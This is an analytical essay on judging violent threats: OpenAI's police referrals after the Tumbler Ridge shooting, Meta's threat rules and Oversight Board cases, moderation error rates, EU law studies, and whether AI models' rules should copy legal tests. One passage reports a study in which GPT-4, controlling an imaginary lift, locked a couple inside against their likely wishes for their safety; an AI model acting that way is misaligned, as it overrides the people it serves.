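People tell chatbots things they would not post online, and they write about violence for many reasons, including fiction, history and anger. Gizmodo reported that in 2025 OpenAI was sending conversations about planned harm to human reviewers, who could alert the police if they saw an imminent threat to others. According to its 2025 help page, Anthropic could disclose user data in an emergency that might result in imminent physical harm or death.

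OpenAI has since said that the reviewers read the surrounding conversation and look for patterns in the user's behaviour over time. A small number of cases go on to a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the overall risk against structured criteria and can consult mental health and behavioural experts. As described, the process resembles professional threat assessment, except that the investigators depend largely on what the user has typed.

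In the best-documented failure of a monitoring system, OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account eight months before the February 2026 shooting but did not tell the police. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the town's secondary school, and finally herself. After the ban, she had opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. O'Leary admits that the company's system for catching banned users who return did not find the second account, and that staff discovered it only after Van Rootselaar's name became public. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed in Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) that OpenAI contacted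 the force after the shooting.

Accounts differ on what OpenAI's staff concluded in June 2025. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports on 30 complaints that people present at the school filed in September. The plaintiffs allege that the company's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that team had any part in the decision, and denied that public relations had influenced it. If the plaintiffs are right, a better classifier would not have helped, because the investigators had already recognised the danger.

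The two sides also describe the messages differently. The Government of British Columbia (2026), which is suing too, refers to "explicit, flagged threats", while OpenAI says it saw no credible and imminent planning. Outsiders may soon be able to judge, because on 3 December a federal judge in California ordered the release of the chat logs on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives.

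A true-threat label would probably have been the wrong tool, whatever the logs contain. The legal definition covers speakers who mean to communicate an intent to commit violence, but a user who describes a plan to a chatbot may not be trying to communicate it to anyone. A legal classifier could therefore reasonably apply the label "not a true threat" to a conversation that ought to alarm any threat assessor.

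### What changed after Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI loosened its referral criteria, and O'Leary also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who come back, and periodic reviews of the thresholds that trigger automated flags. She wrote that the company had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which means before the shooting. OpenAI could also apply the looser criteria to accounts it has already banned, but O'Leary does not mention doing so. In April the chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reports.

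In October OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence. If that happens several times, the company may pause the account, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). Since July OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence.

The same announcement gave a first count of referrals, more than 200 to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not reveal how many referrals led to arrests or charges. O'Leary's letter mentions hundreds of millions of users, so the company referred roughly one user in a million, or fewer, over the quarter. The threshold is evidently still high. Whether it is too high depends on how many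 dangerous users fell below it, and nobody outside the company has the data to estimate that.

The number looks especially small beside OpenAI's reports of child sexual exploitation. The company's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 of those for the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times as many per quarter. The two figures measure different things, and American law requires providers to report apparent child abuse material that they know about but has no comparable general rule for talk of violence. The evidence also differs. An abusive image is itself the offending material, and software can match it against a list of known images, whereas a reviewer has to interpret a conversation about shooting people, and much of what the reviewer needs to know is not in the conversation.

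OpenAI supported its claim that referrals disrupt violent plots by linking to two news reports. Rijo describes one, about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. Police accused him of using ChatGPT for two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and argues that investigators received only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

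The referral may have saved a child's life, or it may have put a man in jail for something he would never have done. We can't tell which from his arrest or release. The lawyer's complaint about the missing replies matters either way, because a sentence that reads like a plan may have been answering a question from the chatbot. Anyone who refers a user should send the whole exchange.

OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to reporting particular measures. A count of referrals would be much more useful if the reports also included the number of conversations flagged, the number that reached each stage of review, and what the police found when they followed up.

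JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) reports that a Canadian bill introduced in June would require technology companies to report their criteria and procedures for notifying the police. This would let outsiders compare companies' thresholds. It is unclear whether OpenAI already had a legal duty to report the account. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, wants mandatory reporting because, as he told Bond, the only people looking at these safety systems are those who profit from them. However, The Logic notes that chatbot conversations are much more intimate than the social media posts that earlier versions of the law covered.

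A duty to report also affects how closely companies choose to monitor conversations. *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데* (정, 2026), by a South Korean lawyer, describes the paradox that a company screening conversations may carry more liability than one that never looks. A company may also face a negligence claim if it stays silent and a privacy claim if it reports. He concludes that companies should decide in advance who decides whether to report and by what criteria, and keep a record that nobody can alter. The dispute over who decided what at OpenAI in June 2025 is a good argument for such a record.

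### What carries over to legal labels

The staged process used in threat assessment is well suited to labelling messages. A specification for true threats will leave many messages undetermined because annotators lack a fact, and threat assessors have a routine for finding missing facts. A school team can ask the student what he meant and ask his friends whether they were frightened. A platform can rarely interview anyone, but it can retrieve the thread, earlier contact between the two people, and any record of blocks or warnings. If annotators had seen the Tennessee girl's thread, they would probably have judged that an informed recipient would not take her words seriously.

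Legal labelling shouldn't adopt threat assessment's default for doubtful cases. Cornell's teams treat an unclear threat as substantive because their next step is to find out more and protect someone. A legal label, however, can support a prosecution, where doubt has to favour the accused. An organisation that does both jobs should send an unclear message to a threat assessor and leave it "undetermined" in the legal record.

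Developers also cannot use the outcomes of these systems as legal labels. A "nonissue" in Lawrence may be a homework essay or a joke between friends. The Tennessee girl's arrest would be an even more misleading label, because it would train a model to treat her sentence as a threat, although the conversation around it strongly suggests that it was a bad joke.

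## What has content moderation on large platforms shown?

Large social media companies judge far more threats than any school does. At the end of 2024, Meta was removing millions of items a day from Facebook and Instagram. It publishes its rules and some estimates of how often it misapplies them, and an outside board reviews a few of its decisions in detail.

### Meta's rule and the legal tests

Meta's current policy, *Violence and incitement*, defines a threat as a statement or image representing "an intention, aspiration or call for violence against a target". This definition covers much of the speech that American courts divide between true threats and incitement, and it is wider than either category. Saying one hopes that someone will shoot a councillor counts as a threat, as does "Somebody has to shoot Councillor Reed", which is not a true threat in the Fourth Circuit. The definition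 does not require that the violence be imminent or likely, or that the speaker realised how he sounded.

In other respects the policy is narrower than the law. Meta permits certain threats against terrorists and other violent people, and treats "I hope they kill the terrorists" as not credible unless specific evidence suggests otherwise. The Supreme Court's definition of a true threat has no exception for such targets and sets no minimum level of injury. Meta's ban on threats of minor violence protects only children, private adults who report the threat themselves, and a few other groups, so a serious threat to slap a film star could be a true threat and still comply with the policy.

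For veiled threats, Meta requires two signals. One must be in the statement, such as a reference to a past massacre or a hint that the writer knows where someone lives. The other must come from the context, such as a report from the target or confirmation from local experts that the statement could lead to imminent violence. Under Meta's current policy, the outcome for James Comey's Instagram post of seashells might depend on whether Donald Trump or a representative had reported it, whereas the legal test doesn't require a complaint.

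Meta can also write rules that an American legislature probably could not. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta announced that it would remove content about QAnon, a conspiracy movement, or Antifa, a loose left-wing movement, if the content also contains a threat signal. A criminal law that singled out two political movements would face a serious First Amendment challenge.

### One post, from a report to an outside board

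On a large platform, software usually examines a post before any moderator does. It may remove the post, leave it up or send it to a moderator. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Involving a Cartoon Depicting Iran’s Supreme Leader* (2023) explains that the company ranks posts for human review mainly by how severe the possible violation is, how widely the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule.

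Meta also uses software to compare new posts with a bank of content it has already judged. The Oversight Board's *Communal Violence in Indian State of Odisha* (2024) concerns a video that Meta removed after such a match. The Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions, agreed that the post broke the policy, but noted that Meta had used the bank to remove many identical videos in the following months. Matching is efficient, but it applies one judgement to every copy, including any that a journalist posts to report the violence.

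The Oversight Board's *Iran protest slogan* (2023) follows a single post through the whole moderation system. In July 2022 a Facebook user posted a cartoon of Ali Khamenei, then Iran's Supreme Leader, whose beard formed a fist around a blindfolded woman. The caption read "marg bar" the government and "marg bar" Khamenei. The phrase literally means "death to", but Iranian protesters often use it to mean "down with". The user posted the cartoon a few days before an official day celebrating the compulsory hijab, and critics tend to organise protests around that day.

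Another user reported the cartoon as hate speech. A moderator decided it was a threat and removed it, which automatically put a strike on the author's account. The strike stopped the author from posting anything for seven days and from taking part in groups for 30 days, but Meta notified the author only of the shorter ban. The author appealed within hours. Meta's software gave the appeal a low priority and later closed it unread. The company blamed a shortage of reviewers during the pandemic.

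The author then appealed to the Board. After the Board chose the case, Meta reviewed the post again and restored it as newsworthy, but still said it broke the policy. By then the hijab day had passed and both bans had expired. In January 2023 the Board ruled that the post had never broken the policy.

### A death threat as a political slogan

The moderator had followed Meta's instructions correctly. According to the Oversight Board, those instructions generally allowed "death to" statements, because Meta considered that death "is not itself a method of violence". But moderators had to remove them if the target fell into one of the high-risk categories on a confidential list. Heads of state were on the list, so moderators had to remove a post that said "death to Khamenei", whatever else it said.

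Meta argued in its defence that it needs "bright-line" rules for the moderators who review ordinary posts, and that only its internal policy teams can weigh context. This is a reasonable concern for a company with over 15,000 reviewers. But a rule based on a phrase and a type of target is about as simple as a rule about threats can be, and in this case Meta used it to remove a post protesting the repression of women.

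The Board accepted that heads of state can be at high risk, and it did not want Meta to allow every "death to" statement. It considered "marg bar Salman Rushdie" different because of the religious edict against the novelist and the attempts on his life. It also distinguished "death to" statements made during the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, because politicians were in danger and English speakers do not generally use the phrase as political rhetoric. Much as the Fourth Circuit does, the Board asked how people who know the language and the situation would understand the words. Linguists confirmed that protesters commonly used the slogan to criticise the regime, which resembles the evidence about "86 47".

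Meta had already temporarily allowed the slogan three times, during protests in 2019 and 2021 and around the 2021 Iranian election. It did not allow it during the 2022 protests because people had criticised it for allowing "death to" statements in an earlier crisis. Yet in September 2022 it allowed "I will kill whoever kills my sister/brother". Taken literally, this sentence is closer to a true threat than the slogan is, because the speaker says he will do the killing.

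After the ruling, Meta allowed the slogan in the context of the protests and began reversing earlier strikes. According to Meta's *Empowering Political Speech During Protests* (2025), the Board compared posts before and after the decision and found about 30% more Instagram posts containing the phrase afterwards, but no significant change in Facebook groups and pages. The new rule may have caused the rise, but the comparison had no control group, so changes in the protests themselves could explain some of it.

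The Board also wanted the public policy to explain when "death to" statements are allowed. The current text mentions high-risk people but not the slogan or others like it. An Israeli airstrike killed Khamenei in February 2026, which supports Meta's view that he was a high-risk person but is not evidence that protesters' slogans had put him in danger.

### How often are removals wrong?

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the estimate behind the decision, which is that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, not counting actions against large spam attacks. In a blog post quoted in EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, blamed the use of automated systems to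 scan for every kind of violation.

Meta decided to use its software mainly to look for illegal content and severe violations, and to rely more on users' reports for less severe ones. In its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta claims that weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States then fell by more than 75%.

A platform can make fewer mistakes without becoming more accurate, because if it halves its removals and the same share of them are wrong, it also halves its mistakes. EMARKETER reports that Meta removed 3.4 million items of hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier, while its actions against bullying and harassment fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million. Social Media Today objects that fewer removals also let more harmful content through, but Meta says the prevalence of violating content stayed about the same in most areas.

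Precision is more informative because it does not automatically improve when a platform removes less. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures, more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put them at around 91% and 92% at the end of the first half of 2026. The December 2024 estimate implied a precision of 80% to 90%, but it may not have covered the same removals, so it is hard to say how much precision has improved since then.

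Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how the company gets these numbers. People label a sample of the content Meta has acted on. Two people may label the same item, and a third settles any disagreement. The sample includes several languages and covers most of the company's enforcement actions.

This is a sensible design, but it measures only whether Meta followed its own policies. A reviewer following the 2022 instructions would have counted the removal of the Khamenei cartoon as correct. The worldwide figures also combine threats with nudity, drug sales and other banned content. Precision on threats could be much lower, since identifying them depends more on context.

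Even at 90% precision, a large platform makes a huge number of mistakes. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports that by Meta's count it made over 36.5 million wrong decisions on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or more than 570,000 a day in total. Meta prefers to compare its mistakes with everything people post, of which it wrongly removed less than 0.1%. That percentage would be small under almost any policy because Meta removes less than 1% of all content, though it is still reassuring for the average user.

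Software can also fail suddenly. Meta disclosed that a bug more than doubled wrong removals for a very brief period in late 2025. In October 2026 the co-chairs of the Oversight Board issued a statement about Meta's handling of a "No Kings" Instagram account, linked to the protest movement against President Trump, and about elections in Brazil and elsewhere (Oversight Board, 2026). Meta blamed technical glitches for the removal, while critics complained of suppression (Combs, 2026). A glitch is a plausible explanation, but a protest movement whose content is removed loses its audience at a critical time whatever the cause.

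Meta plans to hand more of this work to large language models over the next few years and keep people for the hardest decisions. Meta says that in one test new models beat its existing software and reviewers at detecting accounts that impersonate celebrities. Detecting impersonation depends on different facts from detecting threats, so the test gives little evidence of whether a model would have understood "marg bar".

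### When the law makes platforms judge legality

Platforms sometimes have to apply the law as well as their own rules. Meta restricts content in a country if it breaks that country's law but not Meta's policies. Meta reports more than 27 million such restrictions in the second half of 2025, down from over 84 million a year earlier. It attributes most of the initial drop to fewer automated blocks in Indonesia. A change in automated blocking in one country can therefore change the worldwide total by tens of millions, even if people post the same amount of illegal speech.

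Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), the 2017 law with the deletion deadlines mentioned earlier, gave platforms a strong reason to delete. Leuzinger argues that, with fines of up to €50 million, a platform in doubt would rather delete too much than risk a fine. The cost rule gives the same result. If a platform loses one unit in annoyed users by deleting a lawful post and 99 units in expected fines by leaving up an illegal one, it should delete anything with at least a 1% chance of being illegal. But the fines were for systemic failures to delete illegal content, so a single wrong decision carried much less risk than the maximum fine suggests.

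The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has largely replaced NetzDG, has applied in full since February 2024. It leaves the definition of illegal content to national and other EU laws and sets no general 24-hour deadline. A platform that ignores a well-founded notice can lose its protection from liability, so it still has to judge whether posts are legal. The DSA also gives users more ways to challenge a removal. The platform has to give reasons and offer a free internal appeal, and users can go to an independent out-of-court dispute body, whose decisions do not bind the platform. Alkiviadou (2025), in *Moderating Hate or Moderating Rights?*, nevertheless argues that tight deadlines, unclear law and reliance on AI lead platforms to remove too much lawful speech under both laws.

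The DSA requires platforms to report an error rate for their automated systems, how many decisions they reversed after complaints, and how disputes before the outside bodies ended. The reversal rate can be high even if a platform makes few mistakes. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly. Of the affected users, 200 whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, as do 100 whose posts broke a rule. If the reviewers decide every appeal correctly, they will reverse 67% of the decisions appealed, although only 10% of all removals were wrong. The rate could also understate the errors if most wronged users gave up while spammers appealed everything. The outside bodies receive an even more selective group of cases, since most users never get that far. To find the error rate, someone has to check a random sample of removals.

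### Were the deleted comments illegal?

The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024) comes closer to such a check. The think tank, where Alkiviadou works, tracked comments on 60 of the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels of politicians and media in France, Germany and Sweden for two weeks per country in June and July 2023. Software recorded the comments every eight or ten minutes and found that 43,497 of about 1.28 million disappeared. Legal experts from each country then judged a sample of 1,000 deleted comments per platform in France and Germany, and all of the roughly 800 per platform in Sweden.

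The last column of the table multiplies the first two, to show how often a comment was both illegal and deleted.

| Country and platform | Comments deleted | Share of deleted comments that were illegal | Illegal and deleted, per 10,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Facebook | 1.19% | 7.9% | 9.4 |
| France, YouTube | 7.23% | 12.5% | 90 |
| Germany, Facebook | 0.58% | 0.3% | 0.2 |
| Germany, YouTube | 11.46% | 1.1% | 13 |
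| Sweden, Facebook | 0.46% | 5.4% | 2.5 |
| Sweden, YouTube | 4.07% | 5.4% | 22 |

Between 87.5% and 99.7% of the deleted comments were legal, with the highest shares in Germany. The Future of Free Speech suggests that platforms there may have deleted too many comments in order to avoid fines under NetzDG, and that over-removal may be a bigger problem than under-removal.

The first suggestion is possible, but the evidence for it is mixed. NetzDG covered both platforms, yet Facebook deleted a smaller share of comments in Germany than in France. The high German total comes entirely from YouTube. The countries also differed in other ways. French police shot dead a 17-year-old while the French data were being collected, and the riots that followed may have produced more illegal comments there. The largest Swedish news organisations had closed their YouTube comments, so smaller and more radical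 channels replaced them in the sample.

A platform can have good reason to delete a legal comment, for example because it is spam. Almost 30% of the deleted comments on the Swedish Facebook pages were spam. The study also could not establish whether the platform, the page owner or the commenter had deleted a comment. The Future of Free Speech cites Meta's figures for mid-2023, according to which the company itself found roughly 89% to 95% of the content it acted on. Those figures leave out comments that page owners and users delete, so they cannot show how many of the missing comments Meta removed.

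The timing of the data collection could also have lowered the share of illegal comments. The software might have missed comments that a filter blocked before they appeared or deleted within a few minutes, and filters probably catch the most obviously illegal comments fastest. The software also followed only posts and videos less than 48 hours old. NetzDG allowed seven days for less obvious cases, so the study probably missed many deletions that platforms made after considering the law carefully.

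The experts saw the post or video but not the comment that a deleted reply was answering, and they could not investigate what the speaker intended. One German comment that they judged illegal reads "Give him a medal" and complains that the man's boss had fired him. It looks harmless without the video it appeared under. Without the missing comments, the experts may have overlooked other offences or mistaken some jokes for offences.

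The study's design doesn't support the second suggestion, about which problem is bigger. The experts judged only deleted comments, so nobody knows how many of the 1.23 million that stayed up were illegal. If 1% of them were, the platforms would have left up more than 12,000 illegal comments. For a fair comparison, the experts would also need to judge a random sample of the comments that stayed up.

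The study's best evidence of over-removal is that 56% to 83% of the deleted comments, depending on the sample, were general expressions of opinion that were not spam, hateful or insulting. One denied that there was a climate crisis, and another described giving birth without pain relief. If platforms or page owners deleted even half of these, they removed a lot of ordinary speech. The think tank proposes repeating the study now that the DSA applies in all three countries. That would better test the law's effect, especially if it also recorded who deleted each comment.

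### Moving a classifier to another platform

A smaller platform that cannot afford to label its own data may want to reuse a classifier trained elsewhere. *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media* tests how well this works. Its dataset, InViS, contains 30,000 posts from Reddit, the right-wing network Parler and a forum for "incels", a misogynistic online movement of men who say they cannot find partners. Three people labelled each post. They disagreed about 676 posts, nearly three times the 243 they finally labelled violent, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.48.

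About 1.6% of the Parler posts were violent, compared with 0.7% on the incel forum and 0.1% on Reddit, which moderates violent content. If a threshold chosen for Parler were used on Reddit, a much larger share of the flagged posts would therefore be false alarms.

The team trained a simple word-counting classifier and tested it on InViS and an older set of YouTube comments. Each test used equal numbers of violent and non-violent texts, so guessing would be right half the time.

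| Training data | Accuracy on InViS | Accuracy on YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| InViS | 73.6% | 72.3% |
| YouTube | 68.0% | 82.2% |

Moving the classifier between datasets lowered its score by about six percentage points on InViS and ten on YouTube. The team concludes that violent language is similar enough across platforms for smaller ones to reuse existing data, perhaps with a few examples of their own. The figures offer some support for this, but the two datasets use different definitions of violence, and the YouTube set is almost six times as large. Either difference could account for part of the drop. The team did not train on one of the three InViS sites and test on another, which would have kept the definition the same, but they would have learned little from doing so because InViS has only 12 violent posts from Reddit.

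The base rate in these tests was 50%, but the true InViS base rate is 0.8%. At that rate, an accuracy of 73.6% with errors split evenly between the two classes would give a precision of about 2%, even on the same platform. A current language model should do better than this simple word-counting classifier. But many of the texts the classifier missed contained euphemisms or historical references such as guillotines, and a model would also need information about how a particular community uses those references.

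## Should an AI model's own rules copy the legal test?

Meta wrote its own definition of a threat instead of adopting the courts', and AI developers can do the same. But a model also helps users write messages, so it has to judge an unsent draft by what the user might do with it.

### What the developers have written

OpenAI publishes usage policies for its customers and a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Anthropic has a usage policy too, and calls its document for the model a constitution.

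OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. In the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), the highest-ranking rules, called root rules, apply whatever a user or business customer says. They mostly tell the model what to avoid, including behaviour that could cause direct physical harm to people or violate laws. Many other rules are defaults that a user can change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user whose request to be roasted outranks the default against abuse.

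A rule against violating laws refers to the legal tests without stating them. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* shows that the first version also had such a rule, "Comply with applicable laws". Most of the other relevant rules describe harm in OpenAI's own terms. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* goes through the February 2025 version in detail. In that version, the rules closest to threats and incitement concern violent extremism, abuse, illicit behaviour and imminent real-world harm. The October 2025 overview treats a damaging falsehood about a person as a mistake in carrying out a task, like a wrong medication dose, and doesn't mention the elements of defamation.

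OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record two later updates. In December 2025 the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17, which require the model to refuse violent immersive role-play with them. In August 2026 it clarified how the model should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters when a user asks why a named person committed a crime he may not have committed. The notes mention no change to the rules on threats, incitement or defamation.

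The usage policies are closer to legal language. OpenAI's *Usage Policies* ban using its services for "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation", though the list doesn't define these terms. OpenAI also tells customers that its rules are "no substitute for legal requirements".

Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgement. The constitution it published in January 2026 has a short list of absolute prohibitions on extreme harms, such as mass-casualty weapons, and otherwise mostly explains what the model should weigh. It suggests that the model imagine a thousand different people sending the same message and choose the response that would work best for all of them. The constitution mostly leaves threats, incitement and defamation to this kind of weighing, although Anthropic's usage policy forbids customers to incite violence.

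A model may fail to follow its rules, whatever they are. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reports overall compliance with the Model Spec of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those figures also cover matters such as tone, so compliance on threats could be much better or worse. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, argues that developers should report how closely their models follow the published rules. A breakdown by rule would be more useful here than a single percentage.

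### Three requests

Suppose a user asks for a kidnapper's threatening letter to a banker, for use in a novel. Under the legal test, the letter clearly isn't a true threat, because the banker doesn't exist and the user isn't expressing an intention to hurt anyone. The model should write the letter and make it frightening.

The user could be lying about the novel. But if a thousand people made this request and five planned to send the letter, a refusal would fail 995 writers and hardly hinder the other five, who can write a threat without help. The model should respond differently if the "banker" has a real person's name and street address and the user shows no interest in the plot.

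Suppose a user asks for a message to his former partner: "Tell her that if she takes the job in Leeds, I'll send her boss the photos." He says he wants her to be scared. That is unusually good evidence of his state of mind, but the message isn't a true threat because he isn't threatening violence. A model that applied only the American test would write the message, though other laws, such as those against blackmail or harassment, may well cover it. The model should refuse to write it, and could offer to help him say that he is hurt or ask for his belongings back.

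If a court has ordered the user to stay away from his former partner, even a polite message asking for his belongings may break the order, and the model will have no information about the order unless he mentions it. It would be excessive to ask everyone who writes to an ex whether they are under a court order. But if the user says that she has blocked him and he wants to reach her from a new account, that is enough reason for the model to decline, whatever the message says.

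The third user wants a post saying that Councillor Reed took a bribe from a builder. A model cannot tell from the request whether this is true. A model that applied the American fault rule for public officials would also need evidence of what the user knows. It would usually have none, so it would write almost any accusation. A model that refused every accusation no court had confirmed would be useless to a local reporter or a resident with a genuine complaint.

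A better approach is for the model to ask what the user saw and help him say that. Readers can check a claim such as "Reed voted for the contract a week after the builder paid for his holiday", and the user may have documents to prove it. The model should leave out the word "bribe" unless the evidence supports it, and must not invent supporting details. It can also suggest asking Reed for a reply. These steps are ordinary journalistic practice, and they reduce the risk of defamation without requiring the model to decide whether Reed is guilty.

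### The case for copying

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey research on designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. They argue that companies write their models' rules with little public input, whereas people in a democracy can vote for lawmakers, comment on proposed regulations and serve on juries. Courts give reasons for their decisions, and losing parties can challenge those reasons. Laws have also been tested in real disputes, so they contain detail that developers' documents lack.

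A rule against "harmful" messages doesn't settle how the model should treat an angry joke about the President. If the rule copies the legal test, the model can follow *Watts*, in which the Supreme Court held that a similar remark was political hyperbole and not a true threat. A user who thinks the model wrongly refused such a joke can cite the ruling.

The best argument against copying a court's test is that the court's procedures don't come with it. A user whose request the model refuses has no judge, hearing or written opinion, and the company still decides which country's test to copy. A company could instead publish its own detailed rules, explain them and offer appeals. That would provide much of the same benefit as copying the test, though the rules would still lack democratic approval.

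Not every law deserves to be copied, either. Iranian law punishes insults to the Supreme Leader, so a model that followed it would refuse to help a protester caption a cartoon of him. Kolt and colleagues limit their argument to laws made through legitimate processes, and they accept that even those can be unjust in a particular case. They note that civil disobedience is sometimes desirable and that AI systems that never resisted the law might create new problems.

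### The case against copying

Courts designed these tests to limit punishment by the state. A model that declines to write a message imposes no such punishment, and the user can still write it himself. A developer can therefore reasonably have its model refuse requests that it would be wrong to criminalise, like the one about the photographs.

On the other hand, a developer applies the same rule to hundreds of millions of people. If its model refuses to write violent fiction or harsh political satire, those kinds of writing become harder for everyone who relies on it. This is a good argument for narrow rules, but not for rules as narrow as the criminal law, because a mistaken refusal does far less harm than a mistaken conviction.

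Laws also differ between countries. A user in Texas might use a model running in Ireland to write to someone in Germany. Kolt and colleagues list several places whose law could apply, including where the system operates and where the user, the developer or the affected people are located. They suggest that a system could use location data and legal databases to choose which law to apply. The choice hardly matters for many requests, since few legal systems would protect a plain death threat to a former partner. It matters much more for insults and accusations, because German law punishes some insults that American law protects.

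The hardest objection concerns mental states, and it applies differently to the model and the user. If the model writes a threat, it's unclear what would count as recklessness. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that concepts such as mens rea may not suit AI systems. They quote California and New York laws on frontier AI that refer to conduct which would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. That wording avoids calling the model a criminal, but murder and theft require intent when a human commits them, so someone still has to decide what would count as the equivalent in a model.

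A model cannot see what a user intends, but it often has better evidence of it than a content moderator does, because people explain why they want a message and the model can ask them. Some will lie, and a confident liar will sometimes get help. Neither a legal test nor a harm-based rule can prevent that, so it is a weak reason to prefer one over the other.

### Mixed designs

Kolt and colleagues propose using the law as a "lower bound". A model would at least avoid acting illegally, and other rules would cover harmful things that are legal. This fits the photographs request well, but it only covers when to refuse, so a model could satisfy it by refusing everything.

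A developer can also use the law to limit refusals. The model's rules could say that fiction, obvious political exaggeration and opinions that imply no false facts are normally acceptable, with examples from cases such as *Watts* and *Milkovich*. The model would then need a specific reason to refuse them, such as a real address in a fictional kidnapper's letter.

The elements of the legal test are useful to a model even where matching the legal outcome isn't the right goal. The model can check whether a draft threatens someone, whether that person is real, and whether the recipient would take the threat seriously. It doesn't have to establish recklessness before declining, and it can count threats to expose or fire someone as well as threats of violence.

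This design seems the best one for threats, because it keeps the distinctions courts have worked out without adopting a standard of proof meant for criminal trials. It works less well for incitement, where American law protects much advocacy that a developer may not want its model to write. For example, a general call for revolution next year is not incitement, because the action it urges is not imminent, but a developer could still have its model refuse to turn that call into a thousand personalised messages.

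With any of these designs, the developer should log refusals under policy labels, not legal ones, even when a rule's wording comes from a statute.

### Treating a model's rules like statutes

A rule that borrows legal words can still be ambiguous. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes GPT-4 controlling an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm. When told that a deadly virus was spreading outside, the model locked a couple in the lift for their safety, interpreting "harm" to include a risk they might have preferred to take.

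The team then measured how often models give different answers when applying such rules. It adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's original 2023 constitution and asked five open models whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each. For 20 of the rules, at least one model's answer differed from the others' in more than half of the conversations tested. For a rule about equal treatment and another about benefiting humanity, the answers differed in over 85% of conversations.

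Judges often follow a stated method when they interpret statutes. Some keep closely to the words (textualism), while others consider what the law was meant to achieve (purposivism). He et al. turned these and ten narrower legal principles into instructions for AI models, then tested the five most disputed rules on 5,000 conversations. Without such an instruction, disagreement was at or near its highest and the models generally read the rules broadly. A short rule against "threatening content" could therefore be read broadly enough to include the kidnapper's letter.

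In a second experiment the team changed the rules instead. One model judged each reply under all 12 methods, while another model rewrote the rule to make those 12 judgements agree more often. The measure of disagreement was entropy, which for a yes-or-no judgement is

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the share of judgements that say the reply complies. Entropy is 0 if all 12 judgements agree, about 0.41 if one differs, and 1 if they split evenly. The table gives the average over 5,000 conversations that the team had not used for the rewriting.

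| Subject of the rule | Change in wording | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torture and cruelty | "discourage and oppose" to "not promote or condone" | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, reputation, property | "respect" to "not infringe upon" | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | "respect" to "not contain any content that violates" | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | "minimize" to "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
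| Long-term risks | "minimize" to "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Entropy fell by a large amount for the rule that mentions reputation, from 0.345 to 0.096. You would get the same fall if the share of conversations in which one of the 12 judgements differed dropped from 83% to 23%. Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and for the versions in the table, most of them saw no substantial change in meaning.

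But the improvement may have little to do with reputation. A pasta recipe plainly doesn't infringe anyone's reputation, but it's odd to ask whether it "respects" everyone's. The test conversations were a random sample of ordinary chatbot use, so many of them were probably like this, and changing a duty into a prohibition would make them easy to judge. A model still can't tell from the new wording whether truthfully saying that Councillor Reed took a bribe infringes his reputation. Under defamation law, the statement isn't defamatory because it's true.

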